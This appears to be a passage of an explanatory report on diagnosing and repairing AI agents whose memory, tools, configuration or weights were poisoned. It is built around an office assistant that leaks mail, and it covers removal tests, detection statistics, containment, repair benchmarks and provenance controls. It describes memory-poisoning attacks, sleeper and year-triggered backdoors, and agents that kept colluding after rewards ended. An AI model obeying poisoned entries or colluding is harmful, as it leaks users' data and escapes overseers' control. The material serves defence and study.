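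The figure of 21 out of 24 is probably optimistic. It comes from the sixth version of the experiment, after the researchers increased the number of runs for some models and replaced an unsuitable document. In the five earlier versions, the method found the cause in 19 to 21 of 25 cases.

The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases, although two earlier versions had raised one each. This may have been an easy test, because the procedure ends at its first step when there is no harm and so cannot identify a cause. A harder test would use cases where a poisoned tool causes the harm and the memory is harmless. For example, removing a harmless note about how to prepare meeting minutes might stop the assistant from calling a poisoned calendar, and the method would then wrongly identify the note as the cause. Running the two-by-two test first reduces this risk.

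Another precaution is to clean an entry instead of deleting it. In *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites one memory at a time to remove any harmful instruction and keep the useful facts. The agent then continues from the same saved point with each version of the memory. In the paper's example, a flight-booking agent recalls five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while an ordinary-looking one contains an attacker's payment address. Only rewriting the ordinary-looking one prevents the theft.

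#### What it costs

Testing every entry takes many runs. With N entries and K runs per step, the maximum is

K × (N + 1)

The extra 1 is the initial check with the full memory. With 90 genuine documents and one false one, five runs per step means 5 × 92 = 460 runs, each involving three agents. Three runs per step means 276. The method needs far fewer runs if the entry causing the harm is near the top of the list, and only ten, at five per step, if it is the first entry.

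*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) saves work by testing only the entries that the agent retrieved in the harmful session. In Ahad and colleagues' system, three agents each retrieve three documents, so at most nine documents can reach them in one run, and testing those would take no more than 50 runs. *MemAudit* also compares each removal with the same unchanged memory and deletes nothing until the end, so that an early deletion cannot affect later results.

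#### When two entries are each sufficient

Removing entries one at a time fails when two of them can each cause the harm alone. Whichever of the two the investigator removes, the other is still in memory and causes the harm. After up to 460 runs, the investigator would find no cause, although the memory contains two.

Such duplicates are likely in practice. A memory system may save new poisoned entries, and it may also rewrite an earlier harmless entry to include the poison. *MemoryDojo* counts both as spread.

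Tan and colleagues found that removing memory entries became much less useful as the share of poisoned entries grew. They scored each entry by the effect of removing it and by how badly it fitted the rest of the memory, then deleted the worst entries. On a question-answering task, this stopped or nearly stopped the attack when up to 20% of the memory was poisoned. At 25%, the attack still succeeded in 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the model, and at 50% it succeeded in at least 90%. They suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory when that much of it is poisoned.

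Several parts of memory can also support the same behaviour. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of agents that learned to collude while they were rewarded for it and kept colluding after the rewards ended. Wiping both agents' memories stopped the collusion with every model tested. When only one part of memory was removed, such as the past chat or the reasons for earlier decisions, the collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and memory part.

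The two-by-two test does not have this weakness, because restoring a clean snapshot removes all the poisoned entries at once. If restoring the snapshot stops the harm but removing single entries does not, the investigator should suspect duplicates. The investigator can find them by starting from the clean snapshot and adding the suspect entries one at a time, since any entry that can cause the harm alone will then do so. This method misses entries that are harmful only in combination, like the three messages about a faster server that together led an agent to an attacker.

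Testing every combination is rarely practical. Nine entries have 511 possible combinations, and 91 entries have more than 10²⁷. Ahad and colleagues suggest testing the most promising groups first but have not tried it.

If no removal and no combination explains the harm, the entries may be sound and the fault may be in the program that retrieves them. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), which studies how agents' memories deteriorate over time, replaces the retrieval step with an ideal one and leaves the stored memory unchanged. If the agent then behaves correctly, the retrieval step is the likely source. The office could do the same by picking the right notes by hand and giving them to the assistant.

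#### The answer for the office

The assistant recalls three notes when it sends meeting minutes. The first is that the user likes a short summary at the top. The second is a claim that an archive address receives copies of all meeting mail. The third is the assistant's record of an earlier task, in which it sent the minutes to the attendees and the archive. The counts below are also invented.

| Change to the memory | Runs with a stray copy, out of 20 |
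|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Summary note removed | 18 |
| Archive note removed | 16 |
| Task record removed | 17 |
| Archive note and task record both removed | 0 |

Two entries are therefore causing the copies now, and either is enough on its own. If the office had deleted only the archive note, the copies would have continued, and it might have gone back to blaming the calendar or the model.

The attack may still have entered through the calendar, even though replacing the calendar now changes nothing. To check, the investigator gives the assistant a clean memory and the calendar result saved from the session in which the archive note first appeared. If the assistant writes the same note again in, say, 12 of 20 runs, the calendar result could have caused the original note. Together, the provenance label and this experiment are much stronger evidence that the attack came through the calendar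 than either is alone.

### What zero failures prove

The count of zero in the last row does not mean that the leak can never happen again. If the assistant still sent a stray copy with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test cannot exclude at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

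p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Runs without harm | Highest rate still possible | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Twenty clean runs are therefore compatible with a leak in about one email in seven. Even after 300 clean runs, an assistant that sends 50 emails a day could be leaking once every two days. Likewise, finding no false alarms in the 14 harmless cases in Ahad and colleagues' experiment is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 19%.

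Twenty runs are still enough to identify a cause when the harm is frequent. If removing the two entries had made no difference, the assistant would still have sent a stray copy in about 90% of runs, and the chance of 20 clean runs would be 0.1²⁰, which is practically zero. Rare harm is much harder to test. If copies had originally appeared in only 5% of runs, 20 clean runs would happen about 36% of the time without any change. An investigator of rare harm should first look for a request that triggers it more often.

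The bound also assumes that the test runs resemble the tasks the agent will meet later. Poison with a dormant trigger, such as a sleeper memory, breaks this assumption. If a trigger appears in a share q of tasks and causes harm with probability h when it does, the chance that n ordinary tasks reveal nothing is

(1 − qh)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one task in a thousand and always works, a test of 20 tasks has a 98% chance of missing the poison, and a test of 300 has a 74% chance. The office would need about 3,000 varied tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. Repeating one request 3,000 times would not help if that request does not contain the trigger.

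*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance more generally. One successful attempt proves that an attack works, but proof of recovery has to cover every place where the harmful content could become active again. The office should therefore test the request that caused the leak, rewordings of it and other tasks that involve mail, meetings or the archive. Some triggers also require changing the test system. An agent with a backdoor like SilentCall, which waits for a chosen year, would pass any number of tests before that year unless the investigator set the computer's clock forward.

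## Containing the damage, repairing the system and checking the repair

The office's removal tests can take hundreds of runs, and the assistant should not go on leaking mail in the meantime. The office can contain the damage before it knows the cause. Once it has copied the evidence, it takes these steps:

1. Make the assistant's long-term memory read-only, so that no new task can save the poison again.
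2. Disconnect the suspect tools, including any that the assistant never calls, because their descriptions may still reach the model.
3. Revoke every password and access token those tools could reach. An attacker who has already copied the mail password can use it without the tool.
4. Block outgoing mail and other routes to the outside, and stop the assistant from synchronising with other agents.
5. Pause any backup job that overwrites older copies, which may include the last clean snapshot.

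*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends similar measures, which limit what the agent can do and what it can infect, even when nobody yet knows what the trigger is or where the harmful content is.

An office that must keep using the assistant could hold memory writes for review instead of stopping them. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for memory operations that allows this. A write marked for approval cannot be retrieved until a person accepts it, although the option is off by default.

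*AIR* (2026) builds containment, recovery and eradication into the agent's working loop, which could speed up the response. But a poisoned agent may misjudge its own condition, so the office should also be able to carry out all five steps from outside the assistant. Telling the assistant to stop is not enough, since Xu and colleagues found that agents relapsed after a written correction when the harmful preference stayed in memory.

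Containment doesn't reverse earlier actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing turns from an agent's prompt doesn't undo a file change or a request already sent. The office still has to tell the people whose mail reached the stranger.

### Repairing a poisoned tool

If the calendar tool is at fault, the office needs a verified version, one whose code and description match a copy that a reviewer approved. The newest release may not qualify. If the tool runs on the supplier's server, the office cannot choose the version, so it has to either wait for the supplier's repair or find another supplier.

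The office then lists every agent that was connected to the calendar while it was poisoned. Any of them may have saved the calendar's output, so the office searches their memories for entries whose provenance label names the calendar. If the entries have no labels, it can search for distinctive text from the saved tool results, such as the archive address, but this will miss an entry that describes the archive in different words.

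Munirathinam's benchmark PurgeBench supports searching by source. It plants 30 harmful entries in a memory store, runs a clean-up procedure and scores the result:

RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

ER measures how much of the poison the procedure removed, UR how much useful memory it kept, and RR how well the store resists the poison's return. Doing nothing scores zero because ER is zero, and wiping the whole store scores zero because UR is zero.

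Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures. OWASP's content detectors scored only 0.036. They look for signs of injected commands and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false facts. Every automatic method that spared the rest of the memory failed when a harmful instruction was inside an otherwise genuine note from a trusted source, so a person has to review such notes. Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the memory format that did well on it, so an independent test would be more convincing.

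If the tool's code ran on a user's computer, the office should also check that computer's settings. In May 2026, malware in about 323 packages on npm added a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings and a similar task to a code editor's settings. Both ran the malware's password-stealing program again and searched for other projects to infect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, clearing the conversation history or replacing the model would not have been enough. Uninstalling the package would not have been enough either, since the hook and the task were in separate files.

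### Removing poisoned memories

When the memory is poisoned, the office can remove the harmful entries or restore a clean snapshot. Removal keeps what the assistant has learned since the snapshot, but it may miss some harmful entries or delete useful ones.

*MemSecBench* tests how well agents clean their own memories. After its memory is poisoned, the agent gets a neutral request that doesn't identify the harmful entry. A repair succeeds only if the harmful content is gone and every required genuine memory remains. On average across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, kept all the required memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%.

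The success rate ranged from 21.2%, for the A-MEM memory system with Hermes and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to 93.3%, for A-MEM with OpenClaw and GPT-5.5. An operator therefore can't judge how repairable an agent is from its memory system alone. An office that already knows which entries are harmful should do better than these agents, which had to find them.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested repair when the operator already knows which memories are faulty. Each of their 150 cases included a failed shopping, travel or customer-support task and a record of what each step had relied on. Their method has four steps:

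1. Follow the record forward from the faulty memory to everything that depended on it.
2. Keep any conclusion that also has support from a source the fault did not affect.
3. Delete the faulty memory, and set aside derived memories that repeat its facts without other support.
4. Rerun the affected steps that lead to the final answer.

The researchers counted a case as recovered if the new answer was correct. They then gave the last request to a fresh agent with the repaired memory to see whether the failure came back. The last column below is the recovery rate multiplied by the share of recovered cases that did not fail again.

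| Repair | Recovered | Useful memories kept | Failed again, among recovered cases | Recovered and did not fail again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the whole memory | 40.7% | 0% | 19.7% | 33% |
| Delete every memory the task retrieved | 34.0% | 78.9% | 43.1% | 19% |
| Let a language model choose the repair | 77.3% | 100% | 12.1% | 68% |
| Trace dependencies and rerun affected steps | 85.3% | 100% | 26.6% | 63% |
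| Trace dependencies and rerun every repeatable step | 84.0% | 100% | 7.1% | 78% |

The method with the highest immediate recovery rate did not produce the longest-lasting repair. Rerunning every repeatable step took about 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7, but the extra calls are well worth making to stop a leak of private mail. Resetting the memory did badly, probably because many tasks needed facts from the genuine memories.

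Only 42 of the 150 cases involved poisoned memories. The others involved outdated entries, entries about the wrong user or faulty summaries, and the repeat failures were concentrated in the cases with outdated entries. In a second test of 50 tasks, most with several poisoned memories, tracing and rerunning the affected steps recovered 68.0% of cases, and 5.9% of the recovered cases failed again. Resetting the memory recovered only 6.0% of cases.

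These results come from single runs with GPT-4o as the main model. The method also needs software that records what each step relied on, which many agents lack. Wang and colleagues say the method cannot undo irreversible actions outside the agent, such as sending an email.

### Summaries and other derived entries

If the office deletes only the archive note, the task record derived from it can still cause the leak. Chae, Luo and colleagues measured this effect in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), using ordinary false facts, not attacks. After they corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, agents answered 90.7% of 462 later questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised the figure to 99.6%.

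Not every derived entry needs repair. An entry v needs it only if

yᵥ ≠ Fᵥ(X⁺)

Here yᵥ is the stored conclusion, X⁺ is the set of facts after the correction, and Fᵥ(X⁺) is what the conclusion should be given those facts. Suppose an agent concluded that a supplier was acceptable because it had either a licence or an exemption, and the agent had recorded both. If the licence turns out to be false, the conclusion still holds because of the exemption. In the main experiment, only about a quarter of the entries derived from a corrected fact were wrong.

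Chae and colleagues define a certificate as a set of sources that is enough to determine a conclusion. They prove that repair can keep every entry consistent with the corrected facts if the system computed each entry correctly, recorded at least one certificate for it, and recalculates affected entries from all their sources. In the longest chains, a language model recorded only about half of the true dependencies, but following the recorded ones still reached at least 95% of the wrong entries. Following the same number of random links reached about two-thirds of the wrong entries. An office can therefore repair its records from an incomplete history if that history includes the links that determined each conclusion.

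A check for independent support can also be too lenient. Wang and colleagues' method keeps a plan that sets both a destination and a budget even if only one sound source supports it, and only on the destination. The same rule might keep a note with genuine attendees and a false archive address. Wang and colleagues' experiment barely tested the removal of derived memories, because 141 of 143 candidates passed the support check and the method set none aside.

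*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach, withdrawing all affected entries first, rebuilding them from sound sources, and returning only those that pass validation. This reduced the agents' exposure to invalid memories from 69.8–94.3% to zero and recovered 91.1–94.3% of the valid replacements that exhaustive repair produced, at 57–76% of the cost. The results assume a complete record of where each entry came from. For a leak, withdrawing entries first is safer because the assistant cannot act on a doubtful entry while someone checks it.

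Withdrawing too much for too long also does damage. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a repair that weakens suspect memories and then gradually restores the harmless ones. Without the restoration step, one agent's accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 85.0% at the best setting. Another agent's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 38.0%, and one kind of attack on it went back to succeeding every time.

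### Restoring a clean snapshot

Restoring a snapshot also removes harmful entries that nobody has found, as long as the snapshot predates all of them. The office should base the snapshot's date on when the archive note first appeared, not on when the first stray copy went out, because the note may have been dormant for weeks before that. It can then review the genuine notes made since the snapshot and add them back.

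*ElephantAgent* (2026) automates part of this work. It keeps a protected record of the agent's successive states and checks a saved snapshot against that record before restoring it. It then closes the old record so the agent cannot return to the polluted state. In a test with injected content, it restored the latest clean checkpoint in all ten trials, taking a median of 1.8 seconds. Ten trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 26%.

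Traces may remain on the server that runs the model even after the files are restored. Such servers often keep a cache of intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports an audit of 63 cases across seven families of open models. In 25 of the cases, cached data from an abandoned part of a session changed a protected decision, although the text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The problem occurs only if a session keeps its cache through the rollback, so an office that runs its own model should end all old sessions and clear their caches.

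### Checking instructions, configuration and weights

A memory snapshot may not include instruction files, start-up hooks, skills, scheduled jobs or the list of tool servers. The office should compare each of these with a protected copy, even if it has found poison in the memory. Gadgil and colleagues cite a campaign documented by Snyk in which malicious skills changed both OpenClaw's memory file and its identity file. Restoring only the memory file would have left the identity file altered.

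If the weights are at fault, the safest repair is to replace the model with a trusted copy. *Compositional Threat Analysis* advises against relying on further training to clean a model, although specialised methods can weaken some backdoors. Scanning the replacement can help. The same paper reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner cannot inspect memories or configuration files. An office that uses a hosted model has to ask the supplier for a replacement or change models.

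### Closing the entry route first

If both the calendar and the memory are poisoned, the office should first replace the calendar, then clean every memory that received the old calendar's output, and only then allow new writes. If it cleans the memory first and then lets the assistant use the old calendar, the archive note may return after the next meeting. Agents that share or synchronise memories should stay disconnected from one another until all of them are clean.

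The same rule applies when the poison travels from the agent to its software. In the Codex test, the office would switch off the agent, remove the planted AGENTS.md file and the changed settings, and then remove the malicious package. If it removed only the package, the agent could install it again.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies source-first repair automatically to groups of agents. It traces harmful content back to a message, a tool result, a memory or an agent's own response. It then suppresses the instruction, cleans the memory or regenerates the result, depending on the source, and reruns the later steps that used it. In a chain where each agent passed its work to the next, PropGuard reduced the success rate of tool attacks from 44.0% to 6.3% and of memory attacks from 29.3% to 6.7%.

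A rerun can correct the current task without repairing the tool. If the calendar tool's code is poisoned, requesting the attendee list again may return the same false address.

### What remains after the wrong repair

The table shows the harm that remains when a response does not match the cause, and what the office still has to check when it does match. "Both" means that a poisoned tool and a poisoned memory can each cause the harm on its own.

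| True cause | Replace the tool | Clean the memory | Restore instructions and configuration | Retrain or replace the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Harm ends, unless an agent saved the tool's output | The tool still does harm and may poison the memory again | The tool still does harm | Malicious code still runs, and the new model may still obey a poisoned description |
| Memory | The note misdirects the new tool | Harm ends, unless derived entries remain | The note remains | The note remains and can influence the new model |
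| Instructions or configuration | The altered file still loads and may reconnect the old tool | The altered file loads in the next session | Harm ends, unless the agent copied the instruction or installed software | The new model reads the same file |
| Weights | The backdoor can use the new tool | The backdoor waits for its trigger | The backdoor waits for its trigger | A trusted copy ends the harm, but retraining may leave the backdoor |
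| Both | The note still causes harm | The tool still causes harm and may write the note again | Both causes remain | Both causes remain |

Retraining the model when the memory is at fault is especially misleading because the harm may seem to stop for a while. In the reporting example from Ahad and colleagues, the violations stopped for one reporting cycle after retraining, then returned, and the company retrained the model again.

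It is unknown how often this happens. Ahad and colleagues, citing Microsoft research, write that 31 organisations are caught in such a loop. But they earlier describe the same research as finding 31 companies that were poisoning the memories of AI assistants. This is evidence of attacks, but it doesn't show that any victims retrained the wrong component.

### Lasting controls for tools

After the repair, the office needs controls that make the same attack harder to repeat. The main ones for tools protect against different changes.

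| Control | What it protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed code and descriptions | The link between a release and its supplier | A harmful release from the supplier's own systems |
| Version pinning | The approved version against later changes | Poison already in that version, or new code on a remote server |
| Renewed approval after changes | The reviewer's control over what the agent uses | A harmful change that looks ordinary, or changed results under an old description |
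| Component inventory | The ability to find every affected agent | The attack itself, since an inventory prevents nothing |

A signature shows who released a tool, not whether it is safe. In July 2025, an attacker used a stolen or misused access token to add instructions to an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, that directed the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. A signature on that release would probably have been valid, because Amazon's own build process produced the release.

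Pinning would have helped more in the Postmark case. A user who had pinned any of the first 15 versions would not have received the line that copied the mail. Pinning stores a hash, a short value calculated from the file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. The office can pin a remote tool's description this way, but not the code, which it never receives. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review new versions regularly.

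*Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends that reviewers see all the text the model will receive, and that every change to a tool, skill, prompt or policy count as a new release. An inventory should record which agents use each version, and ideally which memories they write to. The office could then use one search to find everyone exposed to the poisoned calendar. The recommendations are sensible, but the paper does not measure how many attacks they prevent.

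The Tool-Guard system from Shi and colleagues separates tools during planning without removing any. It can keep an agent working safely, but the poisoned tool description stays connected and still needs repair.

### Lasting controls for memory

Ahad and colleagues tested a defence that stores a provenance label with each entry. When someone uploads an outside document, the software marks it "external". When an agent retrieves it, the software removes any instruction about which data fields to include. The comparison below uses the false policy documents from their earlier experiments.

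| Defence | How it works | Result against the attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels stored with entries | Marks outside documents and strips their instructions at retrieval | Blocked 107 of 110 attack pairs (97.3%) | Failed on health records with two models |
| FIDES | Tracks trust labels while a session runs | Lost the label between sessions in 101 of 110 pairs (91.8%), and the attack succeeded in all 101 | Does not store labels in long-term memory |
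| A-MemGuard | Uses several validators to judge an entry's content | Missed half the false policies | Blocked 8 of 10 legitimate documents |

FIDES was designed to block attacks within a single session, and it blocked 99 of 101. Its labels were lost when the session ended, but the documents stayed in memory. A-MemGuard wrongly treated genuine documents as suspect, perhaps because company policies are full of commands. Ten documents are too few to estimate its false alarm rate closely, but an office would soon switch the defence off if it kept the assistant from reading most company policies.

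The 97.3% figure measures the label and the removal of instructions together, so a label that nothing acts on should not be expected to produce the same result. The labels survived in all 55 demonstrations, including those on health records, but the two models still failed because of the medical vocabulary in their earlier outputs. The same problem caused three failures in the removal tests.

Summaries create a more general problem, because they can launder a label. If the assistant reads an external document and saves a summary, the software may record the assistant as the author and treat the summary as trusted. A safer rule gives the summary the lowest trust level of any of its sources:

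ℓ(s) = min{ℓ(e₁), ℓ(e₂), …, ℓ(eₙ)}

Here ℓ is the trust level, s is the summary, and e₁ to eₙ are the entries the agent used to write it. A summary of nine trusted notes and one calendar result from an outside server is untrusted. The drawback is that low trust spreads through the memory, since one outside source lowers the level of every later summary. The office could let a person raise the level after review, or have the assistant summarise outside material separately.

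Labels also cannot identify a false statement from a trusted source. *Compositional Threat Analysis* therefore recommends that memories from untrusted content never create rules or permissions, and that the agent seek fresh authorisation before taking a consequential action based on memory. The archive note could then stay in the assistant's memory but could not authorise a new recipient.

### Tests that show a repair has held

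The office can now test the repaired assistant on a separate system with a dummy mail server. It should do the tests in this order:

1. Repeat the request that caused the leak, along with rewordings and related tasks, in new sessions. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean runs would rule out a leak rate above about 1% for requests like these.
2. Search the memory for the poison and its derived entries, then let the assistant retrieve from the repaired store as usual.
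3. Ask for things the assistant should still remember, such as the user's preferred style of summary.
4. Allow memory writes again and run several ordinary sessions with the repaired calendar. Check whether the archive note returns.
5. Restart the assistant, make it compact its memory, restore a backup, and reconnect it to a repaired agent. Repeat the first test after each change.
6. Return real mail access in stages, starting with test accounts, and compare every call with the provider's record of sent messages.

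Deleting an entry does not guarantee clean behaviour. Gao and colleagues deleted planted memories from the store and reran retrieval and the agent. More than 90% of the poisoned responses became clean, but not all. Both of the first two tests are therefore needed, because the search could miss a reworded copy and the repeated request could fail to retrieve one that remains.

The third test guards against the most common failure in *MemSecBench*, where agents removed genuine memories along with the poison. The office should list the memories it needs to keep before the repair, so that it does not judge the result only by what is left.

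The fourth test checks the calendar the assistant will use. A separate test with the saved poisoned result would show whether the same attack could work again. If the assistant saves the archive note in that test, its current memory may still be clean, but the new controls have not fixed the weakness.

The office should judge all these tests by what happened outside the assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis* distinguishes between an agent recognising or refusing an attack, an outside control blocking it, and the system recovering without loss. If the model or its context may still be poisoned, only the last two are reliable evidence.

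Researchers have seldom tested repairs over long periods. In a survey based on 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing derived entries or on testing agents after they start learning again. The office should therefore repeat the tests after some weeks of ordinary use, and keep comparing calls with sent mail in the meantime, because an entry that survived the repair might not affect any task until the assistant next has minutes to send.
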